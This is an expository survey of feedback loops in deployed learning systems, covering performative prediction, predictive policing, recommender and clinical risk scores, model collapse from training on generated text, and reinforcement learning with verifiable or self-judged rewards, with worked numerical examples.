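Lippi attributes identification bias to a correlation between the controller's actions and the disturbance w, which arises because w disturbs the state and the controller responds to the state. But in this equation w(k) affects only the next state, x(k+1), and the noise in Lippi's simulation is white. The disturbance is therefore independent of the current state and action, as in the running example, and a sufficiently flexible network that predicts x(k+1) from x(k) and u(k) has no asymptotic bias from this source. Coloured noise or errors in measuring the state could create a bias.

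The network could still have fitted some noise by chance, since Lippi trained it on only 150 samples. That would be ordinary overfitting, which shrinks with more data and also occurs without feedback. Lippi reports a correlation between the network's output and the controller's actions as evidence of bias, but this evidence is weak because both depend on the state and would be correlated even if the network had learned no noise.

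Poor coverage explains the results better. During data collection, the joint followed a small wave with an amplitude of 0.3. At an angle of 0.3, the cubic term is about 0.004, a sixth of the noise's standard deviation, so the data contained almost no information about it. Lippi then fixed the network's weights and commanded the joint to make large movements. At an angle of 1, the cubic term is 0.15, six times the noise's standard deviation. The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

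In the other 36 runs, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the original controller without a network. This comparison favors the network because it excludes the runs that diverged. Lippi also tried an identification method designed to remove closed-loop bias, but it couldn't supply the missing data on large movements. The resulting model, again with fixed weights, had an error of 0.21.

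When the network kept learning during the large movements, the error fell to 0.0044. A classical adaptive controller reached 0.0062, so most of the improvement came from adapting to new data rather than from the neural network. The learning rate was critical. A slow one gave an average error of 0.71, and a fast one without a limit on the size of each update gave 19.3. Lippi also warns that updating on one sample at a time makes the network forget what it learned in other states. This does little harm on a repeating path, but an exoskeleton that switches between walking and climbing stairs might need to store old data and keep training on them.

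## Predictors that change the outcomes they are retrained on

Many deployed models only make forecasts, but people act on the forecasts, and the results end up in the next training set. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to cases like this, in which deploying a model changes the outcomes it predicts. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a hospital predicts that a patient will need readmission and acts early enough to prevent it. In control terms, the prediction is the action, the predictor is the policy, and retraining means refitting on closed-loop data.

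### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is deployed. Each round of retraining involves collecting data from D(θ), finding the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploying the new model. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would achieve a lower average loss when each is measured on the data that its own deployment produces.

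"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25. It predicts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83%, although the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its prediction is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the mean squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. A developer who minimises this error therefore has a reason to steer outcomes.

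Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / L.

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by 1, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and L limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL/γ. If any one of these conditions does not hold, retraining can fail to converge. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The predictions then alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

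Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models differ by at most a constant times ε/γ, so the gap can be large when the data respond strongly to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal and give conditions under which a developer can search for the optimal one directly.

### How much of the outcome the model caused

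Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, splits the average outcome for each item into two parts:

α f* + β f.

The deployed prediction is f, and β is the strength of its effect on the outcome. The term α f* is the *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, f could be a video's predicted watch time and f* its quality. The platform shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so β is positive.

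Suppose the developer minimises the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. If the average outcome is m, the best prediction is m/(1 + δ), so the next predictor is

(α f* + β f) / (1 + δ).

For a video with α f* = 0.2, β = 0.6, no penalty and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and they converge to 0.5. At that point the prediction equals the average outcome, but it is 2.5 times the part of that outcome that the model did not cause. An accuracy test would not reveal this, because a video with a stable signal of 0.5 and no feedback would produce the same data.

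Two successive updates reveal β. The first raises the prediction by 0.2 and the second by 0.12, so β = 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. The stable signal is then 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2. Two different predictions identify both β and the stable signal, just as two different gains identify a linear system. But the updates shrink by a factor of 0.6 each round, and once retraining has settled they vanish and no longer reveal β, which is the same problem a seller has when the price settles too early.

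With limited data, only the early updates are large enough to estimate β quickly. If each round has 10,000 views and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, each new prediction has a random error of about 0.01. The first two updates then give β with a standard error of about 0.07, but the tenth update is only 0.002, far smaller than the random error. Later random errors still move the prediction slightly and so provide some information, but reaching the same precision from them would take about 130 further rounds. A deliberate experiment that raised the prediction by 0.2 for half of the viewers and lowered it by 0.2 for the others would give a standard error of 0.05 in a single round.

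### When the feedback is strong

With β = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions for the same video are 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and keep growing. Hardt proved that retraining with a penalty δ converges from any starting point if |β| < 1 + δ, so a large enough δ ensures convergence for any fixed β. With δ = 1, the prediction converges to 0.4, which is only half the resulting average outcome of 0.8. If β is the same for all videos, though, each prediction is the same multiple of the video's stable signal, so the videos are still ranked correctly by quality.

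In this case, the performatively stable prediction would be −0.4. It is accurate, since 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.4 = −0.4, but it would rank the best videos last. A developer who has measured β can use Hardt's formula to move directly to this stable point, but doing so would be a mistake on a platform meant to show good videos.

If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the whole predictor to a fixed size before each deployment. Hardt treats the predictor and the stable signal as vectors and proves that, with positive feedback, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most β/(α + β). If the display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, this bound is 0.9, so 22 rounds reduce the tangent to less than a tenth of its initial value.

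These results run against a common worry that feedback loops amplify a model's errors. But they require several assumptions:

- Outcomes contain a part that the model doesn't influence.
- Every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, whichever model is in use. Hardt calls this common support.
- The response to predictions stays the same from round to round.
- The data are unlimited, and the model class can represent the best predictor.

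If the response changes over time, retraining with a large enough penalty still forgets its starting point, but two updates no longer reveal β.

The ranking can also go wrong if some items respond more strongly than others. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 0.2 and β = 0.2, while video B has a stable signal of 0.1 and β = 0.8. Without a penalty, A settles at 0.25 and B at 0.5, so the worse video ranks first. Any δ above 0.4 would restore the correct order, but the platform can't know that threshold without measuring both responses.

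### Learning a prediction's effect from logs

Most developers have logs but have not run an experiment. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses an early-warning system for school dropouts. If the system works, a warning makes a student less likely to drop out. But the students who get warnings are the ones most at risk, so the log can show many dropouts among them, much as the thermostat's log shows high heater power in cold rooms.

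Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when logged data can be used to estimate what would have happened under a different prediction. They train a second model on both the person's features and the recorded prediction. A model that leaves out the prediction becomes less accurate when the deployed model changes. In the linear case, its mean squared error rises by β²d², where β is the effect of the prediction on the outcome and d is the root mean square difference between the old and new predictions. With β = 0.6 and d = 0.5, the increase is 0.09.

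Recording the predictions is necessary but usually not enough to separate their effect from that of the features, because a deployed model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. The same problem arises in control with a fixed gain and no probing. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which the two effects can be separated, and each has a counterpart in control.

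| Deployed predictions | Counterpart in control | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | A probing signal | The new model's predictions lie in the range already tried |
| A more complicated function of the features than their direct effect | A policy with memory, or a nonlinear one | The direct effect is simple, and the two effects add up |
| Discrete, such as "high risk" and "low risk" | A heater that switches on at a threshold | The direct effect is smooth, and the two effects add up |

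As an example of the middle row, suppose the average outcome is 0.2x + 0.6ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction. If the deployed model predicts 0.5x, the average outcome is 0.5x, and an effect of 0.5 from the feature alone fits equally well. If it predicts 0.5x + 0.1x², the average outcome is 0.5x + 0.06x². The x² term can only have come through the prediction, so the prediction's effect must be 0.06/0.1 = 0.6.

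This inference fails if the feature itself has a curved effect, and a second model flexible enough to fit any curve would bring the ambiguity back. Policies with memory and nonlinear policies had the same limits. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for small, gradual changes to a model and advise caution about large ones.

In tests on census data with simulated effects of predictions, adding the prediction as an input made forecasts under a new model worse when none of the three conditions held. The second model transferred well when any one of them held.

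A developer who has such a model must still choose which prediction to issue. In simulations, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) found that using the prediction as an input could greatly raise accuracy, but that the results depended heavily on the rule for choosing predictions. The developer could use the same model to issue the prediction most likely to come true, or the one most likely to bring about an outcome the developer wanted.

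### Random choices with recorded probabilities

Online advertising suits experiments because a system makes many similar choices and the results arrive soon. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) uses causal inference to predict the consequences of changes to Bing's ad placement system.

A standard way to make such predictions is to randomise some choices and record the probability of each. Suppose a system shows advertisement A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After 10,000 visits, A has 270 clicks and B has 50. To estimate what would happen if each had a probability of 0.5, the analyst multiplies every click by its new probability divided by its old one:

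270 × 0.5/0.9 + 50 × 0.5/0.1 = 150 + 250 = 400 clicks.

The standard error is about 37. If B had appeared with probability 0.01, the standard error would be about 110, and if B had never appeared, the analyst couldn't answer the question from the log. The random choice acts as a probing signal, and the recorded probability measures how strongly it probed each option.

The method estimates the immediate results of a choice, but not what happens after the system retrains on those results or advertisers change their bids.

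### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Common support fails when a model's output determines where data are collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple version with one officer and two areas. Each day, the officer visits one area, chosen with probability proportional to the incidents recorded there so far, and any crime the officer discovers adds to that area's count.

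If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the initial counts. If each area starts with one incident, every final share is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area's share of patrols tends to 100%. Hardt's theorem doesn't prevent this because an area without patrols continues to add nothing to the log, however much crime it has.

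Approaching the limit can take an extremely long time. If both counts start at 100 and the model keeps all its data, the area with the 11% rate would typically need about three trillion recorded incidents to receive 90% of the patrols. The loop runs away much faster when the rates differ more and the model discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and discarded about 1% of the records daily. Over 1,000 days, the simulations converged to sending every patrol to the first area, which had 56.7% of the crime.

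Incidents that residents report are a stable signal as long as reporting doesn't depend on patrols. When reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, so most of the error disappears.

Their correction discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to the chance that the officer was sent to that area. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, the model discards 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. On average, the remaining counts are proportional to the true crime rates. The weights in the advertising example serve the same purpose. Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to the data fed into PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without the correction, the predictions fluctuated wildly and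 didn't converge to the true ratio of crime rates, but with it they fluctuated around that ratio. All these simulations assumed that officers discover crime at its true rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

### A reminder to sleep that kept users awake

Recommenders also influence what they get data about. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), a simulated online shop periodically retrained its recommender on customers' purchases. With most of the recommenders tested, purchases became concentrated on fewer items. Customers' behaviour became more alike with some recommenders but not others.

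*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the control group.

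The reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its night use was still 3.6% higher, while the effect on total use had faded after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument and estimated that the reminder raised night use by 93% among users who saw it because of the campaign. This percentage is probably too high, because it compares these users' increase with the average night use of all users. Only people who opened the app at night could be in this group, and they would have used it at night more than average even without the reminder.

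Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to retraining. In their account, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they were interested in it. The campaign acted as forced exploration, and the recommender learned from the response. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in users' feeds was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share of celebrity entertainment was 0.6% higher. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment generally gained the most.

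The random assignment shows convincingly that the campaign caused the increase, but the evidence that retraining caused it is weaker. The campaign may have changed users' habits, and a recommender that responds to those habits would also change their feeds. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, which fits either better recommendations or a greater desire to watch videos. A stronger test would exclude the campaign's data from retraining for a random half of the treated users. Any difference between the halves would come from what the recommender had learned.

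### Clinical scores that change their own training data

In medicine, a successful risk score can make its successor worse. Every month, Scotland's public health agency calculates a score called SPARRA for almost the whole population to predict emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners (GPs) can see the scores and offer extra care to patients at high risk. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when GPs were using version 3 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024).

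Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of admission without extra care and a 15% risk with it, and GPs provide this care when the score exceeds 20%. Version 3 scores these patients at 30%, so GPs act and only 15% are admitted. Version 4, trained on this result, scores them at 15%. If it replaces version 3, the extra care stops and admissions return to 30%. The next version would score them at 30% again, and the scores would keep alternating, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example where no stable model exists.

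Liley and colleagues proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. This protects the patients in the example but slightly reduces accuracy. It would also keep a score high if the risk had really fallen for another reason, such as a better drug. They described the danger but did not measure how much version 3 had changed the data.

A clinical model can also stay accurate because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer, then reserves it for those with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these patients benefit most from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

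Suppose the two groups are equally large. With treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. If patients with fast-growing tumours are no longer treated, their survival falls to 20%, and the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only this measure would conclude that the model had improved. If it retrained the model on the new data, the predictions would be 60% and 20%, which are accurate and performatively stable.

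Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for a simplified setting, that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Its predictions can stay correct only if the outcomes in each group haven't changed. To find out whether a model helps, a hospital therefore has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

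### A legal duty to control feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such loops. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

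The wording fits systems that update themselves while in use. It is less clear whether it covers a score like SPARRA, which stays fixed for years until developers train a new version on data that the old one has changed.

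## Language models trained on their own outputs

A language model can train on text that it wrote itself, and that text may contain no feedback from the world, whereas a bank that retrains its risk model at least learns whether each borrower repaid. In *self-imitation*, a model learns to predict text that it or an earlier version wrote. In *training with an external check*, the model writes many answers, a program such as a test suite or proof checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The program's results are feedback from the world, but they cover only the answers the model tried.

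### Self-imitation and drift

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. With unlimited data, the usual training method makes these probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Hardt points out that if the model wrote all of that text, they already match, so training changes nothing. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia 30% of the time will keep doing so. Every model fits the text it wrote, whereas in the running example, a fixed gain without probing left a line of models that fit the log.

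A model trained repeatedly on limited samples of its own output drifts away from the original distribution. Suppose someone draws 100 values from a normal distribution, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draws 100 values from that one, and so on. The fitted variance is on average 1% too small, because it measures deviations from the sample's own mean. The expected variance therefore falls by 1% a round, to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. By then the mean has also moved, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. No new data come from the original distribution to correct this drift.

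Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the 1% loss on average. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the variance still tends to zero. The average across runs stays constant only because the variance grows greatly in a few of them, while a typical run loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds. The number of rounds before collapse is roughly proportional to the sample size, so this kind of drift is very slow with large samples.

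Rare items disappear first. In a model that learns only word frequencies, a word that occurs 10 times in the original corpus has about an 82% chance of surviving 10 rounds and an 18% chance of surviving 100, according to a formula from Suresh and colleagues. A word that occurs once has a 16% chance of surviving 10. If a word is missing from one round's text, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never returns.

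Variety can shrink much faster if the software that generates the text favours likely outputs, commonly through a lower *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities, and at lower temperatures it picks likely tokens more often. For the normal distribution, a temperature of 0.9 would multiply the variance by 0.9 in every round, leaving about a tenth after 22 rounds, however large the samples.

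### Mixing in real data

A small share of real text is enough to stop a model trained on its own outputs from drifting. Let λ be the share of real text in each round's training data, where the latest model generates the rest. With unlimited data, each round multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies by 1 − λ, so (1 − λ)^t of the original gap remains after t rounds. At λ = 0.1, about a tenth remains after 22 rounds. If a model starts out naming Sydney as Australia's capital 30% of the time and real text never does, its error rate falls to about 3% over those rounds.

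Sampling error also stays bounded. If 10 of the 100 values in each round are real, the error in the mean settles at about 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for 100 real values. The expected variance settles at 95% of the original.

Hardt treats the real text as a stable signal and proves that its share of the training data can shrink towards zero without stopping the model from converging to it. The condition is that the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap between the model and the real text after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

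### The collapse experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) used the term *model collapse* for the degradation of successive models trained on earlier models' output. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often has much less variety.

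Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The tuned model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set, and these continuations became the next model's training set. The researchers measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. When they kept no original data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

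Generating the text with beam search probably contributed to the decline. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it narrows the distribution even without sampling error. But every continuation began from a real passage, which kept the models closer to real text than free generation would have.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that each round's data replace all earlier data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They analysed a chain of linear regressions in which each model generates the outcomes that the next one fits. The table compares their result for accumulating data with earlier results for replacing them.

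| Training data in round n | Error relative to round 1 | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generated batch, fixed size | n | 100 |
| Newest generated batch, n times the original size | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| All real and generated data so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

Each round adds new noise. When data accumulate, the batch from round n makes up only 1/n of the training set, so its noise adds 1/n² times the squared error of round 1, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error. Larger generated batches also help, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found for a normal distribution. If batches doubled in size every round, the total squared error in the regression would stay below twice that of round 1, but after 20 doublings the newest batch would be about a million times as large as the first.

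Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When they replaced the stories with generated ones, each model was worse than the last, and the decline was faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they kept all earlier stories, later models did as well as the first or better. With models that generate pictures of faces, keeping the earlier data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

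Accumulating data limits new sampling error, but it corrects a model's initial errors very slowly because old mistakes stay in the pool. Suppose each round adds a batch of 10% real and 90% generated text to a pool that starts at the size of one batch. By Hardt's formula, the gap then shrinks in proportion to t to the power −0.1. Reducing it to a tenth takes more than ten billion rounds, compared with 22 when each model trains only on a fresh mixture.

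### How serious the threat is

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some papers used the term to mean that the average error grows without limit, others that it rises at all, and others that rare data disappear. Two groups could therefore see the error double and then level off, and disagree about whether the model had collapsed.

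Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst outcomes come from experiments that delete all earlier data after every round, which no developer does. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or diverge, but they do expect models to lose some rare data, which could particularly harm minority groups. They also calculate that sampling error alone would take trillions of generations to cause total collapse. That calculation leaves out low sampling temperatures and imperfect training, which may be why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data.

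*Context Collapse* (2026) reports from earlier theoretical work that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is easiest to understand as asymptotic bias. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean, and 0.1% of the data come from a model whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. The estimate will be biased by 0.001 standard deviations at any sample size. Sampling error falls to that level at a million observations, and beyond that point more data of the same kind barely help. The remaining error is very small in this example, but whether it matters in general depends on how wrong the synthetic data are.

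Models also train on each other's outputs. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. Errors stay under control if every model in the network gets information, directly or indirectly, from a stable source. That source can be real data or a model that was trained on real data and is no longer updated. In one example, a model that learns partly from a stable source still collapses because it also learns from a model that trains only on its own outputs. A developer who mixes in real data may therefore still have a problem if text from another supplier gets steadily worse.

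Some remedies only delay model collapse. The training method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, and models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapsing. Other remedies add outside information. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the training questions are synthetic, but a strong, verified labeller supplies the answers.

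### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Mathematics and programming suit training with an external check because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists proof validity and simulator scores among the possible rewards. Researchers call training with such rewards *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. In a common version, the model writes eight answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

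If all eight answers to a problem fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight more than 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On a harder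 competition test, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

Training can improve a model's average and still lose solutions. Suppose the base model picks each of two methods half the time. Method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves a different 10%, and neither solves the rest. Method A earns more rewards, so training raises its share to 99%.

| Attempts, k | Base model | Trained model |
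|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| 10 | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 66.3% |

The trained model outperforms the base model with one or two attempts but falls behind with three or more. Training has also made method B harder to recover, because the check can reward B only when the model tries it.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves more generally that if each method is the only one that solves some problems, every update that raises pass@1 makes the model worse at at least one problem. A developer can limit these losses by accepting a smaller gain. In the example, requiring the success rate on every problem to stay at or above half its original level would cap method A's share at 75% and pass@1 at 47.5%. Allowing no loss on any problem would rule out any gain in pass@1.

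The theorem has exceptions, for instance when one method is nearly as good as the specialized methods on their own problems and much better elsewhere. Liu also assumes that the model has a fixed list of methods with fixed success rates and chooses among them regardless of the problem. A real language model might learn to use one method on some problems and another on others, or become better at both. The paper's conclusion that RLVR can't widen the range of solvable problems is therefore largely built into its assumptions.

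### Whether training finds new solutions

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct, and finds that trained models then do better than base models at every k. Guessing matters most in mathematics, where many final answers are short numbers. But it can't easily explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where wrong code is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one correct argument for 24 of them.

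Another reply is that improvements on single steps compound in problems with many steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tested this idea by training models only on single steps and evaluating them on unseen problems that combined several. It concludes that practice on solvable problems can make previously unsolvable ones solvable. The base model could in principle have produced these solutions too, but no realistic number of attempts would have found them.

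*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end. This suggests that training can build new features, but it doesn't prove that the model solves new problems.

The losses seem to be concentrated on problems that the base model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can move the model away from its rare correct solutions to these problems, while there is little to lose on problems the base model never solved. Overall, the evidence for a risk of forgetting rare solutions is stronger than the evidence for a fixed limit set by the base model. Yue and colleagues studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake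 its base model. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), theory shows that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already covers the desired answers well. But covering the individual steps may be enough if training can combine them.

### Probes for a language model

The simplest test is to draw more answers per problem. A solution with a probability of 0.001 needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 during training, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Making the trained model's output more random at test time also helped only a little. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although such a penalty might be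 expected to preserve variety.

Other methods choose more carefully what to try. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) aims to keep the model sampling unlikely tokens during training. A curriculum starts with easier problems to raise the model's chance of solving the hard ones. If that chance rises from 0.001 to 0.05, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer.

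Solutions can also come from another model. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k clearly above the base model's at every k. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, train several different models at the same time and compare three ways of sharing their experience:

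- A model trains on all of its peers' answers.
- A model receives only its peers' scores, which it uses to judge how good its own answers are.
- A model receives a peer's correct answer only when all its own attempts at that problem have failed.

Sharing scores makes learning steadier but adds no new solutions, so Liu and colleagues compare it to estimating more precisely without exciting the system. A peer's correct answer, which they compare to an external reference signal, can supply a great deal of information. For example, suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and its peer solves it 20% of the time. If each makes eight attempts, the model succeeds at least once in about 8% of cases, and only the peer succeeds in another 77%.

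Unlike a probing signal, which works because it is independent of the disturbance, a peer's answer is useful because it is correct and the model would rarely have produced it. It therefore mainly improves coverage. However, if all the models trained on similar text, they may miss the same solutions.

### When the model marks its own work

Many tasks have no external check, so developers sometimes let a model judge its own answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and training rewards whichever one the model gives most often in 100 attempts. If the model starts out right 60% of the time, the majority is almost always right, and training pushes its accuracy towards 100%. If it starts at 40%, the majority is almost always wrong, and its accuracy falls towards zero. In both cases the model ends up giving the same answer every time and earning the full reward.

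Average accuracy can still rise. If the model starts at 60% on four fifths of the questions and at 40% on the rest, consistently choosing the answer it already preferred raises its overall accuracy from 56% to 80% without any new information. Early progress is therefore weak evidence that a self-judged reward is sound, and the reward can't be used to identify which fifth of the answers became worse.

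A model may be better at judging answers than at writing them. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers then triples the odds of a correct answer each round, so a model that starts at 40% accuracy reaches 67% after one round and 86% after two. But training usually changes the model's judgement too. If it comes to accept 90% of wrong answers as well, filtering no longer raises accuracy, and the model is only learning to imitate itself. Even in the first round, filtering can't remove a mistake that the model always accepts. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes internal judgement as the main bottleneck for self-improvement, because gains usually level off after a few rounds and faulty reflection can reinforce false beliefs.

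Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting with the writer, but its fixed errors remain, and training can exploit them. An occasional external check on a random sample of answers would reveal both problems. In the example with two possible answers, checking 100 random questions would show about 80% accuracy, although the model's own reward was 100%.

### Where the comparison with system identification breaks down

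Self-imitation fits identification theory fairly well. The target is the distribution of real text, which doesn't depend on the model's estimate as long as the developer can separate real text from generated text, so it makes sense to ask whether the estimate is biased, whether it is consistent and how much outside data it needs.

Training with an external check instead constructs a policy by increasing rewards, so it is closer to adaptive control, where the policy also changes during learning. There is no fixed, unknown system to estimate, as Liu and colleagues write in an appendix on this comparison. The checker is usually a known program, and the developer needs to find an answer that passes it.

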